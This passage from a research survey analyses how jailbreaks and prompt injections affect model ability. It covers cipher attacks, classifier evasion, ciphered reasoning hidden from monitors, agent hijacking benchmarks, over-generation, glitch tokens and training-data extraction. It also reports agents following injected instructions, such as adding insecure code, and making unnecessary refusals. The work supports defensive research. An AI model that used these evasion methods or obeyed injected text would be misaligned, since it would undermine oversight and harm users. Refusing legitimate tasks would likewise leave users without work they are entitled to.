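A model has to decode an enciphered question before it can answer it. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond and found a correlation of 0.79 between successful decoding and accuracy. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Much of Haiku 4.5's loss in accuracy therefore came from failing to decode the questions rather than from difficulty with the science.

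Losses from attacks without ciphers, by contrast, dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 and mostly stayed in single digits after that. GCG's adversarial suffixes caused almost no loss on any of the models.

Jailbreaks that added more tokens reduced accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69, and this pattern held separately for attacks with and without ciphers. The drop in accuracy had no significant relationship with how hard the added text was for a model to predict, a common measure of how unusual text is.

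Losses also tended to be larger on tests that require reasoning. To estimate how much reasoning a test needed, the researchers compared normal scores with and without a prompt to reason first. Reasoning added about 25 percentage points on GPQA Diamond and one point on WMDP, which mostly tests recall. Averaged over all models, jailbreaks lowered scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. Haiku 4.5 didn't show this pattern across the five tests, probably because it often failed to decode the question. Zhu and colleagues call the pattern suggestive, because there were only five tests, which also differed in other ways, including length.

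This seems to conflict with what Nikolić and colleagues found, which was that harder tasks had no higher tax, but a task's difficulty is different from the amount of reasoning it requires. A recall question can be very hard, while an easy school problem may take several steps. An error in an early step will make the final answer wrong, even if each step is simple.

Agents might lose more ability, because their tasks involve many steps. Zhu and colleagues tried nine of the jailbreaks on an agent doing open-ended biology tasks with tools and subagents (helper models it delegates work to). The agent ran on a version of Opus 4.6 trained to help without refusing. It scored 58.6% without jailbreaks and lost an average of 40% of that score with them, far more than the same model lost on the question-and-answer tests. The losses ranged from 1.7% for a simple letter-substitution cipher to 75.6% for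 an attack built on a long series of examples.

The 40% figure is preliminary. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then worked in plain text, which a monitor could easily read, so the researchers told it to keep its reasoning and its messages to subagents in cipher. It did so in between 27.5% and 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Full compliance might have lowered accuracy further, while a more skilful attacker might find a way to preserve more of it.

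The strongest attack in the question-and-answer tests performed much worse on the agent. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to text in the prompt that hijacked the agent's task instructions, rather than to a loss of capability in the model. If they are right, part of the average loss is goal hijacking counted as lost ability.

### Why the two studies disagree about model size

The 92% figure is the worst loss from any single attack on Llama, while the 7.7% figure is an average over 28 attacks on the strongest Claude configuration, so the two aren't directly comparable. Nikolić and colleagues also found attacks that caused almost no loss, and Zhu and colleagues found a few ciphers that remained difficult for every model. The studies do disagree on whether losses shrink as models get better.

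The models in the two studies barely overlap in ability. Both studies used WMDP biology questions, though not necessarily the same ones. The 405-billion-parameter Llama, the largest model that Nikolić and colleagues tested, scored 82.8% without an attack. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the later study, scored 82.2%. The jailbreak tax could therefore stay flat across the Llama range and start to fall only in more capable models. However, a test of biology recall is a rough guide to general ability, and Claude and Llama models differ in training as well as strength.

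The choice of attacks probably matters more. PAIR and TAP, which use a second model to rewrite the question, produced the largest losses on Llama, and Zhu and colleagues used neither. Their jailbreaks insert the question into a fixed template, in most cases with a cipher. An enciphered question still contains all the original information, so a stronger model can recover it, but no model can recover a number that was dropped in rewriting. Stronger models should therefore cope better with ciphers but not necessarily with bad rewriting, which fits both sets of results.

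The studies also prompted the models differently. Nikolić and colleagues required one answer format, whereas Zhu and colleagues picked the best of ten ways of asking. Stronger models more often did best with extra instructions. For Haiku 4.5, simply asking for the answer was most often the best approach. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, it was telling the model to decode the text first, which worked best in 34% of cases. Stronger models may therefore have done better partly because they follow the extra instructions better. The results are still relevant to real attacks, since an attacker can add such instructions too.

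These explanations fit the results, but nobody has isolated them in a single experiment. Such an experiment would run PAIR and the ciphers on both families of models, with the same questions and the same choice of prompts.

### A spoiled question or a damaged model

PAIR's 91% loss would be weak evidence about the model's abilities if PAIR had changed the questions. Nikolić and colleagues anticipated this and told the rewriting model to alter only the context around the question. But the rewriter was GPT-4o-mini, a small model that may not always have followed this instruction. The UnicornMath control can't rule out that PAIR changed the questions, because it only tests the change from apples to bombs, which happens before PAIR starts rewriting. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) argues that current attacks add a lot of noise and often pull answers away from the original request, which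 leads evaluators to overestimate the attacks' success.

Some of the loss is harder to attribute to the question. In one transcript that Nikolić and colleagues published, the problem compares two drug couriers' earnings after 20 shipments. The model had correctly answered 20 kilograms in the harmless version. After a many-shot jailbreak, which doesn't change the question, it reasoned in detail but misapplied the couriers' raises and answered 7. This one error could have been an ordinary mistake, especially since many-shot jailbreaking had little effect on average.

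One check would be to have a person, or a strong model without refusals, try to recover the original question from the altered prompt. If they can't, the prompt no longer conveys the question. If they can but the target still answers wrongly, the target has either misread the question or reasoned badly. Asking the target to restate the question before answering would help distinguish these two errors. The decoding transcripts that Zhu and colleagues examined provide similar evidence.

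If Haiku 4.5 could never read a certain cipher, an attack that uses it hasn't damaged the model, because the attacker has asked for something beyond its ability. The same applies to translation attacks on a model that is weak in Swahili. The relevant baseline is how well the model answers ordinary questions in Swahili, which would probably give a smaller tax.

Multiple-choice tests can make losses look smaller than they are. Someone who guesses on a four-option question is right 25% of the time, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would still keep a good part of its score. Neither study subtracts this, unlike the measure of goal-directedness by Everitt and colleagues, which counts only performance above chance. On GPQA Diamond, which has four options per question, jailbreaks cost Haiku 4.5 about 39% of its raw accuracy but about 64% of its accuracy above chance:

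(64.6 − 39.1) / (64.6 − 25) ≈ 0.64

The same correction raises the loss for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking only from 5.5% to 7.6%, so the gap between weak and strong models widens and the main finding stands. The two-turn prompts also made guessing easier, because the second turn showed the answer options in plain text. A model that had decoded only part of the question could look for the option that matched. The maths problems have no answer options, which is one reason losses there could exceed 90%.

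### Whether the attack was working

A jailbreak that does nothing would have a tax of zero. Nikolić and colleagues addressed this by starting with models that refused, so a later answer usually meant that the attack had worked. This check was weakest for the 8-billion-parameter Llama with a system prompt. It already answered about 30% of the school problems without any attack, so the jailbreak may not have caused some of its "jailbroken" answers.

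Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on biology questions that Claude would have answered anyway. Their results show how well the model works with the attack's text in its prompt, but not whether that text can unlock a forbidden answer. The researchers acknowledge that most of their jailbreaks can't get past Anthropic's current classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. GCG barely reduced accuracy, which could mean either that its suffix overcomes refusals without harming the model or that the suffix no longer affects the model at all. The earlier StrongREJECT scores support the second explanation for some newer models, since GCG worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo but not on GPT-4o or Llama 3.1.

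Boundary Point Jailbreaking uses an automated search to find a string that stops the classifier from blocking a question when placed in front of it. In a separate test, Zhu and colleagues used the attack on 25 harmful biology requests to each of the three models that the classifiers protect, and 92% to 100% of the exchanges got through. On the harmless tests, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only about 2% of its accuracy under the same attack. The closest competitor, which presents the request as part of a fake government biosecurity drill, got through 84% of the time on two of the three models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time, but they reduced accuracy by roughly a third.

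Searching for strings that better fooled the classifier didn't produce more damaging ones, at least for Sonnet 4.5 on GPQA Diamond. Among 135 strings from one search, the classifier's score had almost no correlation with the loss of accuracy. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the string misleads the classifier but hardly affects the model, which still processes the intact question. That would explain why the attack preserves ability.

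This evidence still rests on two assumptions. The evasion rate counts every exchange that the classifier let through, which could include some in which the model itself refused. The accuracy figure comes from harmless questions, and Zhu and colleagues assume that it carries over to harmful ones. A direct test would mark the answers to the harmful requests for correctness, but this is difficult, which is why Nikolić and colleagues used school maths. Even so, the attack evades the classifier so often, and with so little measured loss of accuracy, that there is good reason for Zhu and colleagues' advice that developers' safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, should not rely on jailbroken models performing badly.

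Zhu and colleagues expect the trend to hold for other companies' models, but they tested only Claude, and there is little evidence from other models. Penligent, a security vendor, mentions an automated jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 that retained 83.0% task performance on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. One second-hand figure for one model can't show whether losses shrink as models improve. A replication could use models from Google and xAI. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found numerous universal jailbreaks, meaning attacks that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse, for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could run the attacks that work on Gemini and Grok on weaker and stronger models from both companies, using questions with known answers, to test whether the stronger models lose less performance.

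## Experiments on agents that read hostile instructions

An agent that reads a hostile instruction may do the user's task, the attacker's, both or neither. In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested what makes an agent fail at the user's task by comparing text that garbles the user's request with text that tells the agent to do something useless.

### Noise and plain instructions

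The agents worked in an emulator with 144 test tasks and more than 300 tools, including email accounts and databases. A second language model simulated the tools' replies. The researchers tried three kinds of noise: rephrasing the user's request, swapping letters for similar-looking symbols, and adding an adversarial suffix made with GCG, the method also used in the jailbreak studies. In a fourth attack, they added a sentence in ordinary English after the user's request, telling the agent to ignore its instructions and keep repeating its previous action.

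| Percentage of tasks failed | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | Claude 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 15.3 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| Rephrased request | 14.2 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| Lookalike symbols | 15.1 | 10.1 | 8.2 |
| Adversarial suffix | 15.5 | 13.2 | 20.0 |
| Instruction to repeat an action | 59.4 | 32.1 | 88.1 |

Noise made almost no difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the plain instruction nearly quadrupled its failures. The clearest exception is the suffix on Claude 2, which caused about 14 extra failures in 144 tasks. The researchers had no access to these models' internals, so they optimised the suffix on a different model. A suffix optimised on Claude 2 might have caused more failures.

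The looping agents looked broken, but they were looping because they followed the attacker's instruction. The breakdown was therefore a result of goal hijacking.

Two other results support this explanation. Agents failed more often when noise made up more of the prompt, as expected if the noise was disrupting them, but the length of the injected instruction made little difference, which suggests that its meaning mattered more. Claude 2 also failed fewer tasks than GPT-3.5 Turbo without an attack but far more when told to repeat itself, which a greater readiness to obey can explain but a lack of ability can't.

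Zhang and colleagues used one number for both the agent's failure rate and the attack success rate, so it doesn't separate successful attacks from other failures. The 59.4% includes agents that looped on command, but it could also include some that stopped to ask a question and some that would have failed anyway. The agents also judged their own success at the task, although the researchers checked a sample by hand.

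The failure rate can also undercount hijackings. In another test, the injected sentence told the agent to use an irrelevant tool, and the failure rate rose only to 26.4%. An agent that used the irrelevant tool and then finished the user's task would count as a success, so the attacker may have controlled some of the agents counted as successful.

In the emulator, the hostile sentence was part of the user's own message, so the agent had some reason to obey it. The researchers also built two working agents, one for Gmail and one for spreadsheets. An instruction to repeat an action worked 90% of the time on the Gmail agent and 85% on the spreadsheet agent when it was in the user's message. The same instruction worked only 20% of the time when it was in an email and never when it was in a spreadsheet. A command to carry out a specific wrong action worked 60% of the time from an email. Agents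 therefore treat some outside text as if their user had written it, an error known as role confusion, but whether they do depends on the agent and the command.

Looping instructions were also harder to detect than instructions to steal data. When the researchers asked the underlying model whether an instruction could be harmful, it flagged every attempt to steal data and none of the instructions to loop. When they asked specifically about deliberate malfunction, it flagged 20% of the full prompts that contained a looping instruction. Each repeated action is harmless by itself, which may be why a filter that looks for harmful requests misses the loop.

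### Separate scores for the user and the attacker

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores the user's task and the attacker's task separately. The benchmark combines 97 user tasks in a simulated office, Slack workspace, bank and travel agency with attackers' tasks to make 629 test cases. In each case, a tool returns text containing the attacker's instruction. A program checks the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's own report.

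The table gives success rates for six of the ten models. In this attack, the attacker presents the injected text as an important message from the user.

| Percentage of tasks completed | User's task, no attack | User's task, under attack | Attacker's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 25.4 | 25.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9 | 34.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6 | 52.5 | 11.3 |
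| GPT-4o | 69.0 | 50.1 | 47.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2 | 51.2 | 33.9 |

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. They attribute this to weak models often failing at the attacker's task even when the injection has redirected them. Command R+ fits this explanation, since it completed only a quarter of the users' tasks and almost none of the attackers'.

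A model needs some ability to be useful to an attacker, but models of similar ability can differ greatly in how readily they follow an attacker's instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 were about equally good at the users' tasks, but Llama 3 completed the attacker's task more than twice as often. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as capable as GPT-4o but completed the attacker's task about a quarter as often.

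Most of the models also did worse at the user's task under attack. A comparison of different wordings on GPT-4o suggests that this happened because the models obeyed the hostile text, not because it impaired them. Three weaker wordings achieved the attacker's goal in only 4% to 6% of cases, and the agent failed the user's task 31% to 33% of the time, about as often as with no attack. The "important message" wording achieved the attacker's goal in 47.7% of cases, and failures at the user's task rose to about 50%.

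The researchers also tried text meant only to derail GPT-4o, including a request to stop, swear words and a warning that the text was illegal. None of it blocked the user's task more effectively than the ordinary hijacking attack did. This matches the emulator result, where telling an agent to do something else stopped its work more reliably than noise did.

Even separate scores can miss a partial success. One attacker's task was to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to someone. GPT-4o often completed one part but never both, so the attack scored 0%. *Render Before Reading* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, notes that a transfer to the wrong account also counts as a failed attack, even though the agent tried to send the money. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) found that four of the five benchmarks it examined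 relied mainly on yes-or-no checks like these, and recommends examining the agent's whole sequence of actions.

### Agents that start but don't finish

Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *WASP*, recorded how often agents started the attacker's task and how often they finished it. The tests ran on working copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and a forum similar to Reddit. The attacker could only post as an ordinary member. The 21 attacker goals included deleting the user's project, giving the attacker access to it and changing the email address on the user's account.

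Across five models, with 84 attempts each, agents began following the hostile instruction in 23% to 86% of attempts but achieved the attacker's goal in only 1% to 17%. The lowest starting rate anywhere in the paper was 16%. OpenAI's o1 started following the instruction 72 times and achieved the goal 14 times, or in 19% of the attempts it started. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started 42 times and finished three times, and GPT-4o started 19 times and finished once.

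Evtimov and colleagues concluded that the agents were not capable enough to finish. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence" in its abstract. If this is right, the protection will disappear as agents improve, and the researchers warned that more capable agents might be more vulnerable unless developers added defences. The o1 results fit this warning, since o1 had the highest rates of both starting and finishing.

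The experiment doesn't establish that inability was the cause. The researchers checked that each goal was achievable on the website, but separating inability from refusal also requires a comparison with legitimate requests. A model might also refuse some of the goals, such as posting an insult, no matter who asked.

In *Harness Matters*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) matched each attack with a harmless task that required the same interactions with the page. They counted a failed attack as a successful defence only if the agent could complete the harmless task. Attacks succeeded 32.55% of the time on the open-source agents tested.

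Wu and colleagues also found that security depended on both the model and its harness, the software that shows the model web pages and carries out its actions. An apparent limitation of the model may therefore be a limitation of its harness.

Completing the harmless version shows only that the agent had the ability before the attack. If an agent completed it and then got stuck in a loop on the hostile page, the test would count this as a defence, even though the hostile text had disabled the agent.

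An attack can also fail because the agent is waiting for more information. In *Render Before Reading*, no attack succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5 under its default prompt. The records showed that this was partly because the agent often put off financial actions when the instructions lacked details. The researchers therefore added a prompt telling it that it had enough information to act and shouldn't ask for clarification. An attacker might overcome the agent's reluctance by supplying the missing details.

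### Clicking a pop-up and completing the attack

Agents in late 2026 still begin to follow far more attacks than they carry out fully, although the newest models rarely begin. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on nine simulated websites, with 100 attempts per model on each site. A small language model revised the attacks using the results of earlier attempts. For attacks placed on web pages, the researchers recorded whether the agent clicked the attacker's link or button and whether the attacker's goal was met at the end. They also tested instructions added directly to the user's message.

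| Percentage of attempts | Clicked the pop-up | Attacker's goal met through pop-up | Attacker's goal met through user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 42.3 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 | 14.0 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.6 | 23.6 |
| Qwen3-VL | 69.2 | 8.0 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 63.1 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 45.6 | 8.4 | 15.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5.4 | 0.5 | 32.5 |
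| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 39.8 |
| All models | 52.4 | 17.1 | 31.5 |

Overall, agents clicked 52.4% of the pop-ups but met the attacker's goal in only 17.1% of attempts. At most about a third of the agents that clicked went on to complete the attack, and the share may be lower because an agent can sometimes reach the goal without clicking. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 2.2% of attacks hidden in ordinary page text, where it never clicked the attacker's link.

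A click is also weak evidence that the agent's aim has changed. These pop-ups cover the page and typically claim to be a security check or a required step, so an agent might click one just to get back to the user's task. When the hostile text was part of the ordinary page and blocked nothing, agents clicked only 25.8% of the time, but they met the attacker's goal in 15.9% of attempts, almost as often as with pop-ups. Many of the extra clicks on pop-ups may therefore have come from agents that were still trying to help the user.

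Some attacks probably went unfinished because the agents were unable to complete them. Even without an attack, the agents completed only 61.9% of the users' tasks on these websites. Attacks also succeeded less often on sites where the attacker's task was long. On Skyscanner and Walmart, where nearly all of these tasks needed at least ten actions, agents clicked in about 42% of the page-based attacks, and the overall attack success rate was about 13%. On Facebook and YouTube, where none needed that many, the click rate was about 43%, but the overall success rate was about 23%. Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake, but also more chances to notice that something is wrong.

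The results for Qwen3-VL suggest that inability doesn't fully explain the failures. When the attacker's instruction was in the user's message, this model met the attacker's goal 35.5% of the time, so it could do at least that share of the tasks. But it met the goal in no more than about 12% of the attempts in which it clicked a pop-up. If the tasks were about equally hard, something other than inability must have caused many of the other attempts to fail. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents may abandon the attacker's path after starting on it.

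Their benchmark can detect when an agent makes a harmful change and later undoes it. It checks separately whether the agent completed the user's task, whether it achieved the attacker's goal and whether a harmful change was gone by the end. However, they don't report how many of the unfinished attacks ended in recovery, and an agent that turned back before changing anything wouldn't count as having recovered.

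Better attacks might also narrow the gap. In a test on Qwen3-VL, removing parts of the system that adapts the attacks lowered the success rate from 14.6% to between 10.3% and 12.0%, while the click rate hardly changed. Huang and colleagues concluded that adaptation mainly helps agents finish the attack. This evidence is weak, because two repeat runs of the complete system had success rates of only 12.1% and 11.0%, close to the results with parts removed.

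Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in the test, rarely started the attacks placed on web pages. Their click rates averaged 1.9% and 4.1% across the nine websites, compared with 69.1% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Inability can't explain the low rates, because both models often completed the attacker's task when the instruction was in the user's message. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 32.5% of attempts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the paper reports 39.8% in its detailed results but 32.9% in its discussion. These models seem to have become much better at ignoring instructions on web pages, but not at questioning instructions that appear to come from the user.

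These results partly reduce the concern raised in *WASP* that more capable agents could finish more attacks. These two agents start so few attacks that the overall success rate on web pages is close to zero. But the attacks in this test were fairly restricted, and a stronger attacker might get the same models to start more of them.

### Attacks rewritten after each failure

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much revising an attack helps the attacker. Most of their injections came from real websites that a deployed browser agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. They tried the original text on seven agents, using 1,024 tasks. When it failed, they had strong language models rewrite it based on what the agent had done, for up to 64 attempts per task.

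The original injections achieved their goals in 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, while the rewritten ones succeeded in 30.7% to 95.4%. Part of this increase could come from having 64 chances instead of one, since an attack with a 1% chance of success would work at least once in 64 independent attempts about 47% of the time. But a real attacker can also try repeatedly, so a low success rate for fixed text is weak evidence of how well an agent would withstand a persistent attacker.

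The researchers divided the goals into two groups. Some required only a change to the agent's answer, such as giving the user false information. Others required the agent to change something in the application.

| Percentage of tasks on which an adapted attack succeeded | Answer only | Application changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
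| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

Every agent was less likely to change the application than to alter its answer. The drop was by far the biggest for Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, while the older DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 achieved at least 90% of the goals that required a change. If inability were the main reason, the weaker models should have had the biggest drop, so the stronger models were probably declining to act or treating actions with lasting effects more cautiously. Asking each agent to make the same changes for a legitimate user would test this explanation.

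Models sometimes follow attacks that they can recognise. The researchers showed fifteen models the attacked pages and asked whether they contained an injection. Separately, they gave the models a user's task on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it correctly flagged the same page when asked. Some of these detections may have been lucky, since the models also flagged many harmless pages, but the models evidently could spot attacks and often failed to use that ability while working.

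In that test, Claude Sonnet 5 both identified and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, but in the adaptive experiment the original injections achieved their goals on only 2.1% of its tasks. Sonnet 5 may again have started injected tasks without finishing them. The difference may also reflect the criteria used, because a language model judged whether an agent had followed an injection, while the adaptive experiment checked whether the agent had met a specific goal.

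### When the agent does both tasks

An agent may return to the user's task after leaving an attack unfinished or after completing it. The "important message" in AgentDojo even tells the agent that it can do the user's task afterwards. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) notes that an agent can call the attacker's tool and then complete what the user asked for. Separate averages for the two tasks can't show how often an agent completes both, because that requires counting both results for each attempt.

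Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, made this count for a model they had trained to ignore injected instructions. They tested it on 1,838 cases from DTaP, a benchmark of realistic agent tasks. Their training reduced the attack success rate from 50.8% to 7.6% and raised the model's success rate on users' tasks under attack from 65.8% to 74.5%. The model's abilities changed little in tests without attacks, so the improvement on users' tasks probably came from obeying fewer injected instructions. This is further evidence that obedience accounts for some of the apparent damage that injections do.

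Refusal can also look like a loss of ability if an evaluator counts only completed tasks. On AgentDyn, a set of 60 harmless tasks in which the agent has to adjust its plan to what it reads, GPT-5.5 completed 83.3% and Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70.0%. Chen, Peng and colleagues inspected the results and found that unnecessary refusals accounted for a substantial part of Opus's lower score.

In 75 of the 140 attacks that still succeeded against the trained model, the agent also completed the user's task, so an operator who checked only for task completion would have missed more than half of the successful attacks. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a software environment. A project file contained a claim that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran code that used an insecure method. The agent did both, so the user got a working repair along with a security weakness.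 Many of the successful injections similarly presented the attacker's request as a necessary step in the user's task.

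## Experiments with prompts that make a model fail at its own task

In most of the agent experiments, the user's task failed because the agent followed someone else's instructions. Other hostile prompts spoil the task without replacing it. They can make a model collapse into repetition or nonsense, reason at needless length, or give more wrong answers. These effects can all raise costs or lower quality, but they differ greatly in what they do to the model's abilities.

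### Output that never ends

A language model normally ends a reply by producing a special marker. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, measured how easily a prompt can delay this. Their over-generation factor compares the length of the reply, L, with the model's context window, C, which is the amount of text it can normally handle at once:

over-generation factor = L / C

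The researchers trained a small program, by trial and error, to write text that leads to long replies. They tried it 1,000 times on each of four small open models, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. A run counts as a stall if the model reaches that limit without producing the marker.

| Model | Factor, no attack | Factor, attack | Stalls, no attack | Stalls, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.66 | 2.70 | 2.3% | 46.0% |
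| Llama 2 7B | 0.36 | 2.04 | 0.2% | 28.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Phi-3 wrote about 11,000 tokens on average under attack and failed to stop in nearly half of the runs. Pythia's replies almost doubled in length, yet a smaller share of its runs failed to stop than without the attack, so longer output doesn't always mean more endless output. The chat version of Llama 2 always stopped, but Phi-3 was also trained to follow instructions, so that kind of training can't be enough protection by itself. Manu and colleagues did not test any large or long-context models.

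Reply length is also a poor guide to what has gone wrong. This test measured only length, so a coherent essay and an equally long page of noise would get the same score. Two of the models, Llama 2 7B and Pythia, had been trained only to continue text, so they had no clear point at which they should stop.

Some replies may be long because the model is following an instruction, as with the agents that looped when told to. In a separate comparison, a plain request never to stop writing produced an average factor of 0.96 on Phi-3, against 1.39 for prompts found by automated search. On a third model, DeepSeek-Coder, a few random words did as well as the searched prompts (0.50 against 0.49), although the paper says that its search beat every alternative on every model.

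Geiping and colleagues examined the text of the replies as well as their length. Their attack on a Llama 2 chat model raised the average reply length from 128 tokens to 6,019. They had searched for a string that would make the model repeat a greeting, and at first it did. But once the model left its usual chat format, it continued with gibberish, so the attacker controlled only the beginning of the output before the model broke down. The researchers point out that a stricter limit on reply length would have contained the cost, though the user would still have received gibberish.

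Models that reason step by step often copy names from the code they analyse into their reasoning, and this weakness can lead to either capability breakdown or goal hijacking. *When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that planted strings in code for a small model to copy. Depending on the string, the model looped, stopped early, refused a harmless request or declared safe code vulnerable. The loop is a breakdown, while the false verdict is an output the attacker chose. All of these attacks worked in a simplified setting, but the ones that made the model stop early failed in a more realistic one. Li and colleagues estimated that finding strings that work across many requests would take over 8,000 days of computation, although one simple looping string worked for three different requests on another small model.

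### Glitch tokens

A single token can also disrupt a model. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins described how tokens such as "SolidGoldMagikarp", now known as glitch tokens, made GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave strangely. According to *GlitchMiner* (2024), glitch tokens can cause repetitive, nonsensical or unrelated output.

Glitch tokens exist because developers usually build the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, separately from the model and with a smaller set of data. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that the tokenizer can therefore contain tokens that rarely or never appear in the model's training data. The paper introduced automatic methods for finding these tokens and tested the methods on many open models, so that developers can remove the tokens or filter them out of users' input. OpenAI had already patched the worst ones in GPT-3. The problem persists, and *GlitchPatch*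 (2026) proposes a repair for models that have already been trained.

The nonsense caused by a glitch token is one of the clearest cases of capability breakdown, because the token contains no instruction. Yet Geiping and colleagues repeatedly found such tokens in strings that a search program had built to make Llama 2 produce chosen outputs. A token that confuses a model on its own can therefore also be part of a string that makes the model produce what an attacker wants.

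### A breakdown that leaks training text

A breakdown can give an attacker information as well as disable a service. Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that a repetitive request could make ChatGPT abandon its normal chat behaviour. The model complied for a while and then started writing other text. Much of it was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied directly from the model's training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that covers the same work, reports that the model left its task almost every time and emitted training data 150 times as often as in normal use.

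Nasr and colleagues designed the attack to make the model fall back from its chat training to its original objective of predicting the next token in ordinary text. ChatGPT failed as a chatbot but could still reproduce memorised passages, which was all the attacker needed. Whether this counts as lost ability depends on the task, as it did with the classifier that detected rulers instead of cancer.

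The attacker still has to find the real training data among the nonsense. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports a later test on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in which the model stopped doing the repetitive task in 44% of 3,750 outputs, but only 0.35% of the tokens that followed were verbatim training data. The paper concludes that the low yield and the difficulty of checking the text make the attack prohibitively expensive.

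The same paper also reports making Gemini 2.5 Flash break off this way, with no attempt to extract training data. It describes this as re-enabling a known attack, which suggests the ordinary version no longer worked. The attack failed on GPT-5-mini, which kept repeating itself as instructed. Continued repetition protects the training data, but an over-generation test would record it as a stall if it ran to the length limit.

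### Long reasoning on a decoy problem

A model can also waste thousands of tokens while working normally. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed harmless but laborious decoy problems in material that a model reads to answer a question, such as a web page. The model solved the decoy in its reasoning, which users often can't see, and then answered the original question as usual. The extra reasoning leaves whoever pays for the tokens with a much larger bill.

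Researchers tested nine models on two sets of factual questions and three tasks that require reasoning about a long story. The largest increase was for OpenAI's o1.

| o1's task | Reasoning tokens, no attack | Reasoning tokens, attack | Increase | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (factual) | 160 | 7,440 | 46× | 100% | 100% |
| FreshQA (factual) | 570 | 7,150 | 13× | 91% | 95% |
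| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10× | 34% | 30% |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6× | 56% | 64% |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6× | 74% | 72% |

The decoy added roughly 6,400 to 7,300 tokens in every row, so the 46-fold increase cost the operator about as much as the sixfold one. The multiple was so high on SQuAD because o1 normally needed very little reasoning there.

Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that the attack preserves accuracy is nearly true. Accuracy changed little on the factual questions, but on the three story tasks it fell in 21 of the 27 comparisons between a model with and without the attack. The average drop was about three percentage points. Each comparison used only 50 questions, so a single difference means little, but the overall pattern suggests that the distraction slightly impairs the models.

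The researchers also planted decoys in files that coding agents read. Reasoning increased by up to 4.3 times for OpenAI's Codex, 2.8 times for Anthropic's Claude Code and 12.7 times for OpenCode, an open-source agent running the model Kimi K2.6. All three agents still passed every test of the code they wrote.

Newer models did not resist the attack better. On the same kind of question, Claude 3.7 used about 1,700 reasoning tokens under attack and Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900. Three programs for detecting prompt injections flagged none of the decoys, perhaps because the decoys, like instructions to loop, look harmless. Having another model remove irrelevant material worked better against decoys woven into the surrounding text, but it also removed information the target model needed and cut accuracy by roughly half. A monitor that can read the target model's reasoning should be able to spot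 the decoy, since the model works through it there.

OverThink does not fit the definition of capability breakdown well. The planted text tells the model to solve a problem, and the model solves it competently before returning to the user's question. This is goal hijacking in which the model does the attacker's task as well as the user's. An operator couldn't tell this from the bill alone, because 7,000 tokens cost the same whether they contain careful work or gibberish.

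### Irrelevant sentences and wrong answers

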